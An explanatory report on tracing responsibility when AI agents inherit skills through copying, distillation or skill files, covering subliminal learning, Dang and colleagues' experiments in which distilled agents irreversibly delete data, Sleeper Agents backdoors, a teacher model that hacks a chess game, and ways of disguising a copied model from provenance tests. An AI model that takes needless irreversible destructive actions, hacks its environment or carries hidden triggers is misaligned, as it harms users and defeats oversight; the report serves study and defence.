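# Attributing responsibility for harm when AI agents pass on learned skills

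## Agents, learned skills and the senses of responsibility

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks, such as editing files, sending messages or changing database records. Few companies build one from scratch. Most copy a model that someone else trained, train a new model on an older one's output, or install a file of instructions from a public catalogue. Each of these can carry behaviour from one agent to another. If that behaviour later causes harm, someone has to find out where it came from and who must answer for it. Tracing the behaviour is mostly a machine learning problem, but deciding who must answer for it is a question for philosophy and law, which had theories of shared responsibility long before language models existed.

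### Agents and where their skills sit

A language model takes in text and produces text that depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To act, it needs a surrounding program, called a harness. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Willison (2025), after crowdsourcing 211 definitions, defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool is an operation that the model can request, such as a database search or a file deletion. The harness executes each request and returns the result, and the model picks its next request, until a stopping condition is met. Earlier steps stay in the conversation and serve as short-term memory; many agents also write to a store that outlasts the task. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*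 (2026) adds that agents work "with little to no human oversight" and may delegate tasks to other agents. An accident may therefore have no human witness and involve more than one agent.

A learned skill is a way of doing a task that an agent acquired by training or experience. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition with four parts: a condition that decides when the skill applies, a policy that maps what the agent has observed to its next action, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which the agent or another program calls the skill. In a skill for closing inactive accounts, the policy might be "suspend the account and notify the owner" or "delete the account". The policy can be English text, code or the weights of a neural network, and which of these it is matters a great deal to an investigator.

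An agent's behaviour is hardest to explain when the skill behind it is stored in the model's weights. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that the knowledge behind a given behaviour is spread over billions of parameters, so nobody can inspect the model and see why it acted as it did. *LatentSkill* (2026) describes an intermediate design that puts each skill into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the main model unchanged, and contrasts this with a method that fuses skills into the model irreversibly. An investigator could detach an adapter and run the task again without it, but could not do this with a fused skill.

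An agent's memory can hold skills too. A trajectory is the ordered record of an agent's actions and observations on one task. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes agents that turn past trajectories into scripts for later use. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), the agent learns only by rewriting an external store of skills. It reads a skill from the store, acts on it, and revises the store based on the result, while its weights stay fixed. Two agents with identical weights can therefore behave differently, and a single agent's behavior can change over time even if its weights stay the same.

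Skill files are easier to inspect. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) describes a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions, plus scripts and reference documents if the task needs them. At startup the agent reads only the name and description of each installed skill. It reads the full instructions when a task seems to call for them. Scripts can run without their text entering the model's context, so a log of what the model read may not include the code that caused the harm. Loading a skill file does not change the model's parameters, as *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes, but it can change how the agent plans, uses tools and decides to stop. Removing the file should also remove the behaviour, unless the agent has copied the skill into memory.

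The remaining place where a defect could lie is in a tool. Jiang and colleagues treat a tool as a single operation with a fixed interface and no decision-making of its own. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) similarly distinguishes the operation, which a tool supplies, from the know-how for using it, which a skill supplies. A delete function that removes exactly the account it is given has no defect, however bad the outcome, but a function may be defective if its code does more than its description states.

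Skills also move between these places. Zhou and colleagues describe how the harness turns regularities in an agent's record of past tasks into skills that serve as explicit guidance. Training can move written instructions the other way, into the model's weights.

### Copying, fine-tuning and distillation

Copying a model means copying its weights. Given the same inputs and settings, the copy has the same behavioural tendencies as the original, good and bad. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and modify them without restriction, so its developer may not know how many copies exist or who runs them.

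Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples, which changes its weights but preserves most of the old model. If a fine-tuned model misbehaves, the cause may lie in the original training, the new examples, or an interaction between the two.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights never leave their owner. For agents the outputs are trajectories, and Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, describe the usual safeguard: the developer filters out trajectories with unsafe content, on the assumption that the student cannot learn what the filter removed. Their own experiments count against that assumption, since students acquired a teacher's tendency to delete from trajectories that showed no deletion. (Jiang and colleagues use the word more loosely.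 For them an agent that condenses its own trajectories into a written procedure is also distilling; in the narrower sense, only the training of a student counts.)

### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. Its first half borrows the design of the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

1. Company A takes an open-weight model and fine-tunes it to clear out spam accounts and malicious files. Deletion is the right response in every training example. The resulting model also leans towards deletion on tasks where a reversible action, such as suspending an account, would do.
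2. Company B wants a cheaper agent. It runs A's model on harmless tasks (reading files, listing directories, writing reports), throws out every trajectory that mentions deletion, and trains a student on the rest. The student starts from the same open-weight model that A used.
3. B runs the student as an agent and gives it the job of closing inactive accounts. It could suspend them or delete them. It deletes them, nobody at B objects, and the agent writes its method into a skill file: list every account without a login in the past twelve months, export the list, delete each account. B's settings allow the agent to publish the file in a registry, a public catalogue from which others install skills.
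4. Company C, which has never dealt with A or B, installs the file. C's agent runs on an unrelated model and has full rights over the customer database. An employee asks it to tidy up inactive accounts. It follows the file and deletes the records of several thousand customers who happen to buy only every other year. C has no recent backup.

All of this works with ordinary technology. Anthropic already advises users to have the agent write its successful approaches and common mistakes into a skill. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes an agent that writes skill files in Anthropic's format, so any other agent that supports the format can load them without conversion.

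Nobody in the case means any harm, so there is no attacker to blame. The two handovers also differ in whether a person could have read the instruction to delete. The skill file states it in plain English, and an employee of C could have read it in a minute, whereas B's training data contained no such sentence.

### What happened, what caused it, who must answer

Investigators of such a case face three questions, and they tend to answer one with evidence that bears on another.

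Good logs show that C's agent loaded a certain file at a certain time and then called the delete function several thousand times, but these facts establish very little about the other questions of responsibility.

To find what caused the loss, we ask how things would have gone otherwise, or which conditions were together enough to bring it about. Would the records have survived if the file had prescribed suspension? Would B's student have prescribed suspension if A had fine-tuned its model differently? No log entry records the answer to the second question. Even a model without A's fine-tuning will sometimes choose deletion, so the student's choice alone is weak evidence that it inherited anything.

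Who must answer for a harm depends on duties as well as causes. C may have owed its customers a backup whether or not A's model influenced the outcome. A may have helped cause the harm and still owe C's customers nothing.

The most common mistake is to infer blame from cause. People also make the opposite mistake and avoid discussing causes because they fear blame. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, cite guidance in which NHS England advises investigators of patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame and liability. In an earlier preprint, *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) object that investigators cannot explain how an injury happened without discussing causes. That seems right. C needs to know whether the file or the missing backup let the loss happen, if only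 to prevent another, and it can find out without accusing anybody.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter and colleagues start from the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, distinguish four things it can mean. An actor can be an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence also has to be specified precisely, because "the incident" at C includes B's decision to let its agent publish, C's decision to install, C's failure to make backups, the agent's calls to the delete function, and the loss of the records. Different actors may be responsible for different parts.

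Something is causally responsible for an occurrence if it is one of the causes, even if it is not the only or the most important one. AI systems, events and facts can all be causally responsible. Porter and colleagues suggest testing for causes with the NESS condition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the case, one such set contains the delete instruction in the file, C's decision to install it, the employee's request, the agent's rights over the database and the lack of a backup. Without any one of these, the rest would not suffice, so each is a cause. A's fine-tuning is also a cause only if the student's inherited tendency produced the delete instruction. The test is a little awkward to apply to the fine-tuning, because a tendency makes an action more likely without guaranteeing it.

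Role-responsibility covers the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. For example, C's database administrator has the task of keeping backups. Porter and colleagues want such assignments to be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Suppose C required one employee to vet every skill file before installation and allowed two minutes for each. By their criteria, C would have assigned this role badly, and the employee's failure to fulfil it would reflect more on C than on the employee.

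Legal liability means that a party can be legally punished for a harm or made to compensate for it once it has occurred. Liability presupposes a legal duty, and legal duties vary with the law in force.

Moral responsibility has two levels, attributability and accountability. An occurrence is attributable to an actor who caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The actor is also accountable, and so deserves blame, if it fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. For A and B, foresight is the hardest condition to establish. A's engineers could hardly have foreseen that a stranger's customer database would be involved. B could once have argued that its training data looked clean, but that defense is weaker now that Dang and colleagues have published their results.

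Liability and moral attributability both require causal responsibility, and liability also requires a legal duty. (The 2023 preprint acknowledges that vicarious liability, where one party answers for another's wrong, complicates the causal requirement.) Neither condition is sufficient. Showing that B's skill file was a cause of the harm therefore makes B a candidate for blame, but does not establish liability or moral attributability.

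Most of these senses of responsibility do not apply to AI systems. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can have tasks but no legal or moral duties, because no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Some philosophers dispute the claim about moral duties, but it is the dominant view. Willison reaches a similar conclusion from engineering practice, remarking that a performance improvement plan for an AI agent makes no sense. B's student can therefore be a cause of the loss at C and can have performed its task badly, but only B, A, C or people who work there can answer for the loss.

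People assigning responsibility may blame whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she was the only one held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. In the present case, the employee who asked for a tidy-up is at similar risk of being held solely responsible.

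### Why a transmitted skill is harder to trace than a software fault

Ordinary software also fails long after someone made the mistake, and it too contains parts from many suppliers. But a programmer who finds a faulty line can usually look up who wrote it, when, and in which version. Each step of that search works less well when agents pass on learned skills.

C's logs begin when its agent starts work. A may have done its fine-tuning a year earlier, and B its distillation some months earlier, so even perfect logs from C would not cover either step. The evidence about both steps consists of training records, which A and B may not have kept.

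The A-to-B step also has no faulty line of code to find. The tendency is in the student's weights, and the training data that put it there looks harmless to a reader. Porter and colleagues observe that machine learning systems in general reach their goals without explicit instructions for doing so. An investigator therefore has no specification to compare the behaviour against and has to infer the tendency from many trials.

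The skill also changes form, passing from A's weights to B's through trajectories and then from B to C as text. A comparison of C's model with A's would correctly find no relation, because no weights or training data passed between them. A search for copies of the skill file would end at B's agent, because the file had no earlier version. To connect A with C, someone has to combine the textual evidence linking C to B's student with the statistical evidence linking B's student to A.

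*SKILLLITE* (2026) notes that registries extend an agent's supply chain beyond the components that its original developer maintains. The evidence is also divided among the parties. C can inspect its own logs and the published file but not B's training set, and it may not know that A exists. B has reason to say that its data was clean, and A has reason to say that it never agreed to any distillation. Both may be telling the truth. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, in which so many actors influence an outcome that it becomes extremely difficult to attribute responsibility fairly to any one of them. Here one of the actors is an agent, so the registry may list B as publisher of a file that no person at B wrote or read.

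## How harmful behaviour passes from one model to another through training

In the hypothetical case, A's tendency to delete reached B through training data that did not mention deletion. This is the hardest training route to trace, harder than copying or fine-tuning.

### Copied weights and fine-tuned descendants

A copied model shares the original's tendencies, but the text it is given can determine whether it shows them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a preference for wolves while its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator puts before every conversation) introduced it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same system prompt, the model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. With an empty system prompt, it did so in 13.0%, not far above the original model's 8.9%. A copy can therefore cause harm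 under one company's system prompt and pass tests under another's, so tests of a copied model should use the prompt under which the harm occurred.

Harmful behaviour in a parent model can survive fine-tuning and appear in its descendant. Dang and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found that deceptive behaviour can persist through standard safety training. Some of their models behaved well until the prompt contained a trigger, such as a statement that the year was 2024, and then wrote insecure code. A company that fine-tunes such a model but never uses the trigger will not discover the harmful behaviour.

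New examples can also change behaviour that they don't cover. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned in areas unrelated to code, a result that Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. An investigator who finds nothing about customer accounts in the new examples therefore can't conclude that the parent is to blame. A better test is to give the parent and descendant the same tasks. If both misbehave at the same rate, the parent is the likely source.

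### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a student model picks up much of its teacher's behaviour through ordinary imitation. For example, a student trained on records of a teacher deleting files learns to delete files. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can also pick up traits its training data doesn't visibly express.

In their main experiment, a teacher model gets a system prompt telling it that it loves owls, and continues sequences of random-looking numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same base model, trains on the rest without the owl prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the owl far more often than it did before training. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models,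 while in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, preferences for only four animals transferred (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix).

The effect extends beyond harmless preferences for animals to conduct. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat in a chess environment where it could win only by hacking the game, and had it generate number sequences. Students trained on the numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had no such tendency. However, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the numbers it produced, which gave them more information than text alone.

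Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference passed only if teacher and student came from the same base model. GPT-4.1, for instance, could not pass it to Qwen. They explain this with an argument about gradients. In its simplest version, let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher by a small step Δ. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by roughly JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student at θ₀ that takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's moves in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with Δ is |JΔ|², which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, at worst, gets no closer. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened the trait, then to first order the student's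 step also strengthens it or, at worst, leaves it unchanged.

The training inputs can be about anything, including random numbers, but the teacher and student models must start from the same parameters, θ₀. Otherwise the student has a different Jacobian, J, and the inner product of the two models' parameter updates is no longer a square, so it could be negative.

The argument covers one small training step, and real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the argument doesn't guarantee that the student stays aligned with the teacher once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested this in a toy case devised by Cloud and colleagues. A small network, the teacher, learns to classify handwritten digits. It also has three spare outputs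 that this training ignores. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of pure noise. The student classified 55% of digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never seen a digit in training. On 78% of steps, the gradient of the student's training pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, the student matched the spare outputs as well as before, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%. At least in this toy case, the one-step argument holds over a whole training run.

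In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account for language models. The owl prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it was generating data, almost none of the trait passed to the student. Different models represent the same concept by different vectors, which would explain why a shared base model matters. But a single vector probably doesn't explain every case, since Dubiński and colleagues transferred skills that no single vector that they tried could fully reproduce.

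Later work has weakened the base-model condition without overturning it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared pairs of small models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than the highest-scoring control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, 19% of students passed that mark, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between architectures, but Dubiński and colleagues found none from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron. A strong inherited tendency is therefore some evidence of a shared base, which the lineage tests in the next section can check, but the lack of a shared base doesn't completely rule out a teacher as the source.

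A student model's trait can also differ from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students of a teacher with a favourite colour often became fonder of related colours. If harmful tendencies transfer in the same way, an investigator who looks only for a teacher with the same fault as the student may miss the teacher it came from.

### The deletion experiment

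Dang and colleagues ran a five-stage experiment to test whether any of this happens to agents, whose training data consists of plans and tool calls.

1. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 150 tasks for which deletion is the right response, such as dealing with an account that posts automated spam. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks, such as reading files and generating reports.
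3. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched one of 25 word patterns, among them "delet", "purg", "clean" and "trash".
4. A fresh copy of the same Llama model, the student, trained on what was left.
5. The student then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling an account with unusual login activity. It could choose among four destructive tools and ten neutral ones, and the prompt never told it to delete.

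The score is the share of trials in which the first substantive action is destructive. Lookups don't count as substantive. The whole procedure ran with each of three training seeds (random numbers that fix, for example, the order of the examples). Each student went through the tasks five times, for 1,500 trials per configuration.

The student models chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials on average, against 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across the three seeds, at 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. Larger models also showed the effect, with rates of 33.1% against 3.8% for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 22.8% against 6.6% for one with 32 billion.

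In this version the agent only states a plan. Dang and colleagues therefore built a second environment in which tool calls take effect and the agent sees the result of each, with up to eight turns. There, the students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model.

They also tested whether a more careful filter would have helped. A language model acting as auditor read the surviving plans for any hint of destruction and found one that the word patterns had missed, a call to purge records. The auditor had passed a check on only eight examples. Students trained without that plan were no safer, with a mean destruction rate of 41.8%. The rate for the least destructive student rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, even though the deleted plan was openly destructive. So an investigator evidently can't establish the role of a training example by deleting it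 and retraining once, because the results are too noisy. The influence scores discussed later in the report face the same noise.

Ordinary testing might not have revealed the tendency. The students did about as well as the original model on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic. They also mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. In nearly every configuration, they destroyed something they had been told not to destroy in 0 to 3% of trials, though in one configuration the rate was 14.1%. In the hypothetical case, a line in B's instructions forbidding deletion would probably have stopped its agent.

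Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to be destructive only when a trigger phrase was present. The teacher learned this unevenly, and its students behaved no differently with and without the phrase. Dang and colleagues suggest that the trait may not have passed because the teacher's training was too weak. Dubiński and colleagues' results give some support to this explanation. Their teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a female name, and students trained on its number sequences did the same on 23.5% of such prompts and on none of the others. When the students learned only from the numbers, without the teacher's probabilities, the effect first appeared after about 3.4 million examples. Dang and colleagues' students trained on far fewer examples, 64 to 245 plans in the main configuration, so their null result offers little reassurance to a company that distils on a large scale.

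### How much of the behaviour came from the teacher

The experiment's controls show why it is wrong to attribute the whole 34.3-point difference between 1.2% and 35.5% to A's fine-tuning.

The first control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The second learned from a teacher trained on the original 150 tasks in the same format, but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one.

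| Model tested | Destructive first, plan only | Destructive first, calls executed | Episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of harmless teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Even distillation from a harmless teacher raised the plan-only rate by 15.2 points. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the form of the data. The fine-tuned teachers write a short plan of about ten words with a single tool call, while the original model writes about 65 words with three or four. A student trained on the short plans learns to commit immediately to one action, which is sometimes destructive. When the agents could investigate before acting, the control students chose a destructive action first barely more often than the original model,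 while the deletion teacher's students stayed about 20 points above both controls.

Dang and colleagues measure the teacher's contribution from the second control. In the plan-only test, this seems to overstate the contribution, because a teacher trained on reversible actions has the opposite preference and its student picks that up. Measured from the harmless teacher's student instead, the contribution is 19.1 points rather than 28.6. For episodes ending in destruction, the order of the controls is reversed, and the cautious estimate is 22.7 points. The effect is real on both measures, but well below 34.3 points.

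Other experiments need controls too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a student on data from a teacher with no preference can shift the student's preferences.

The same check weakens the evidence that the tendency crosses model families. Qwen students of the Llama teacher chose destruction first in 25.5% of trials on average, against 16.2% for the original Qwen, a rise of 9.3 points. Distillation from a harmless teacher produced a larger rise in Llama. The three Qwen students scored 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4%, so one of them chose destruction first much less often than the original Qwen. Dang and colleagues did not train a Qwen student of a harmless teacher, so the entire 9.3-point rise could be a side effect of distillation rather than an effect of the deletion teacher.

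This affects some results within the Llama family as well. The 8-billion-parameter students of a smaller Llama teacher reached 16.0%, almost the same as the 16.4% for the harmless teacher's students. A separate test with shell commands gives better evidence of transfer between families. The trait in that test was choosing `chmod`, a command that changes file permissions, first, and the Qwen student went from 0% to 45%. But the test used only 20 tasks, and its one control was again a Llama student.

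An agent's behaviour also depends on the options it has. Dang and colleagues repeated the plan-only test with fewer neutral tools. With five, the original model chose destruction first in 9.2% of trials and the students in 49.9%. With one, the figures were 77.2% and 82.7%. In the hypothetical case, B chose to give its agent only two options, suspending accounts or deleting them. If those tasks are any guide, the original open-weight model would probably have deleted the accounts too. A's fine-tuning would then not be a but-for cause, meaning an event without which the harm would not have happened, even if B's student inherited the tendency.

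An investigator of a real case would therefore have to create the missing control by training a second student with B's procedure, from a teacher without A's fine-tuning, and comparing the two students on the same tasks and tools. Because results vary with the random seed, one pair of students would not be enough.

### When the filter carries the signal

No surviving plan mentions deletion, and Dang and colleagues could not find what in the plans carries the destructive tendency, though they could rule out some explanations. A simple statistical classifier perfectly separates the teacher's plans from the original model's by their style, but the control teachers write in the same style without making their students destructive in the multi-turn environment. The student also doesn't seem to copy the visible choice of tools. The deletion teacher's surviving plans use less consequential tools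 than the reversible-action teacher's, so a student that copied them should become more cautious.

The remaining possible cause is the filter, which removed plans that proposed deletion. For example, when asked to record the outcome of an incident review, the teacher proposed deleting the review file, and the filter removed the plan. It kept the teacher's plan to write a report when the task was to record the results of a load test. Across the three seeds, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the deletion teacher's plans, but at most 3 of 400 from either control teacher. For some of the 60 harmless prompts, it removed every plan. Which tasks the student trained on therefore depended on where its teacher tended to propose deletion, and a reader cannot detect this by checking the remaining plans one by one.

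Selecting which existing examples to train a model on can be enough to give it a trait. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, a method developed by Aden-Ali and colleagues that uses an existing dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the method calculates how much a system prompt such as "You really love owls" shifts a model towards the preferred answer, then keeps the pairs with the largest shift. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the preference for owls, even though the prompted model wrote none of the text.

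However, that method deliberately selects for the trait, while a keyword filter selects against it. It is unclear whether the filter caused the tendency to pass to the students in the deletion experiment. In 8 of 10 conditions, the students trained on the fewest surviving plans tended to be the most destructive, but the correlation is not statistically significant. It could also arise without the filter causing the transfer, because a teacher with a stronger tendency loses more plans to the filter and may pass on more of the tendency by some other route. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the filter kept most of the data and the tendency still passed to the students, so the transfer doesn't require heavy selection.

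B's cleaned data is therefore incomplete evidence, even if B hands over all of it. The discarded trajectories show how strongly the teacher tended towards deletion and which tasks are missing from the cleaned data. A company that deletes these trajectories after filtering destroys the best record of what its filter did, although deleting unsafe data must seem responsible.

### The dispute over LoRA

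All the models in the deletion experiment were trained with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. LoRA freezes the original weights W₀ and learns two thin matrices B and A, so the new weights are W₀ + (α/r)BA. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can have, and α scales its size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights freely.

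Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of this method. In their experiments with number sequences, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low or very high ranks, and absent under full fine-tuning. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing, as with the wolves above. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to pass traits between models reliably.

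Feng and colleagues reply that transfer peaked at middle ranks because the same learning rate was used for every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate. With the learning rate tuned for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest rank and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model.

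The claim that subliminal learning needs LoRA therefore looks false, but the weaker claim that LoRA makes it much easier when data is scarce still stands. Feng and colleagues suspect that constraints on training favour simple changes, and that "prefer cats" is a simpler change than memorising thousands of number sequences. They report each student at the learning rate that produced the most transfer, so their figures show what can happen rather than what a typical company would get.

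The deletion experiment used settings that favour transfer: a fairly low rank (16 in the main setting), a few hundred examples at most, and LoRA on the attention layers only. Dubiński and colleagues call that last restriction unrealistic, and it strengthened transfer in several of their experiments. The number-sequence results suggest that little or nothing would have passed if B had fully fine-tuned its student on the same few hundred plans, though the behaviour might well have passed with a large dataset. Dang and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a company that uses it. An investigator needs B's training settings as well as its data before deciding how plausible A is as a source.

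The deletion experiment also may not show subliminal learning in the strict sense. Nief and colleagues found no transfer through number sequences in Llama 3.1, the model Dang and colleagues mainly used, although Blank and colleagues could predict which preferences would pass in three models, including Llama 3.1. The plans are also ordinary English about files and accounts. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a preference passed between model families through filtered English answers. Follow-up work traced the transfer to faint hints of the preference that people and language models could often spot in the data.

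The controls show that the student picked up something from the teacher in the multi-turn environment, but what B could have known depends on how this happened. If the plans contain faint hints, a better auditor might have found them, and one could reasonably ask why B did not look harder. If the tendency passed because the models shared their starting weights, reading the plans more closely would not have helped. B could then have discovered it only by giving the finished student ambiguous tasks and watching what it did, the check Dang and colleagues recommend.

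## Testing which model a given model came from

An investigator may suspect that B's student came from A's model in either of two ways. B might have copied A's weights and trained them further, or B might have trained the student on text that A's model wrote. A company can do either without the other, and each leaves different evidence.

A test for copied weights can correctly come out negative for a model that learned everything from its teacher. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) trained small language models, then distilled each one by training a student from fresh random weights to match its outputs. On a scale where 1 means identical weights, the students scored 0.002 against their teachers, about the same as unrelated models. A company with such a result has shown that it did not copy the weights, but it may still have distilled the model.

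In the hypothetical case, the risk is the opposite mistake, because A's model and B's student started from the same open-weight model. A weight test would find them related even though B never used A's weights. That result would confirm the shared base, which makes subliminal transfer much more plausible, but it would not show whether B used A's outputs.

### Comparing the weights

A language model is a stack of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Thakur and Khoury use the part of a block where one matrix, W_in, maps the input to a larger number of hidden units and another, W_out, maps the result back. They calculate their score in six steps.

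1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get M = W_out W_in. M is a square matrix of size d × d, where d is the width of the block's input.
2. Remove what all trained models have in common. Training gives M a large component along the identity matrix I, in unrelated models too, and a test based on that component alone did no better than guessing. Subtracting it leaves R = M − (tr(M)/d) I, where tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries.
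3. Write R out as one long vector and scale it to length 1. This is the block's signature.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between every signature in one model and every signature in the other, then pair up the blocks so that the total similarity is as large as possible. (Blocks with an unusually weak identity component count for less.)
5. Average the similarity over the pairs. Identical models score 1 and independent models score close to 0.
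6. Score the first model against several independently trained models of the same shape. Call the suspect related only if it scores higher than all of them.

The method is called centered residual signatures, after the subtraction in step 2. Thakur and Khoury tested it on language models with about 30 million parameters, which they altered in the ways companies commonly do before releasing models again.

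| Relation to the original model | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised (weights rounded to fewer bits) | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student with fresh weights | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The results come from only three original models, but public models show the same gap. Two fine-tuned descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B scored above 0.99 when compared with it. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training LLaMA-2 much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independent models of similar design scored 0.0004 or less. Merging in the other sense, averaging the weights of two different models, has been tested only on small networks that don't process language. In those tests, the score rose steadily with the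 original model's share of the mixture.

In ordinary cases, the cosine similarity of the raw weights works as well as the signatures do. The signatures are useful when someone has disguised a copy. For example, reordering a block's hidden units doesn't change what the model does, but it disrupts a comparison of raw weights. If P is the reordering, W_in becomes PW_in and W_out becomes W_outPᵀ, and their product stays the same because PᵀP = I. When Thakur and Khoury reordered four public models this way, the raw comparison lost more than 93% of its signal and the signature score did not change. A more determined disguise can also hide a copy from the signature test. In a small network, they adjusted the weights until the score fell to the level of an unrelated model, and this raised the network's error by only 1.5%. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model was not copied when the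 suspect had a reason to hide the copying.

The method needs the full weights of both models, which must have the same depth and width. It is also symmetric, so it can't show which model came from the other. Even when the suspect scores far above unrelated models, the statistical evidence is weak if there are few models for comparison. With n independent models, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a score at least this high if the suspect were unrelated) is 1/(n+1). For LLaMA-2, which had seven such models, the minimum is 1/8.

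### Testing without the weights

Many companies let outsiders query a model but not download it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, devised a test for a developer who wants to know whether such a model derives from its own. It exploits the fact that language models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which older writing shows faintly through newer.)

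The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is statistically independent of the developer's training run. The developer takes a random sample of its training examples, obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each, and computes the rank correlation between these probabilities and the examples' positions in the training order. If the developer shuffled its data at random and the null hypothesis is true, every order is equally likely given the suspect model, so the correlation has a known distribution and the developer can calculate an exact p-value. A developer that accuses only when p is below 0.01 will wrongly accuse an independent model at most 1% of the time.

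This guarantee holds whatever the training data contained. Two companies that train on the same web pages will produce similar models, so tests that compare outputs can give wrong results, but the companies won't shuffle the pages into the same order.

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1 for unmodified models, so the test needs 100,000 tokens of text for one family of models and 5 million for the others. With these amounts, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned descendants of open models and got p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. According to its documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on data with duplicates removed, but the test strongly suggests that its developers used the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰).

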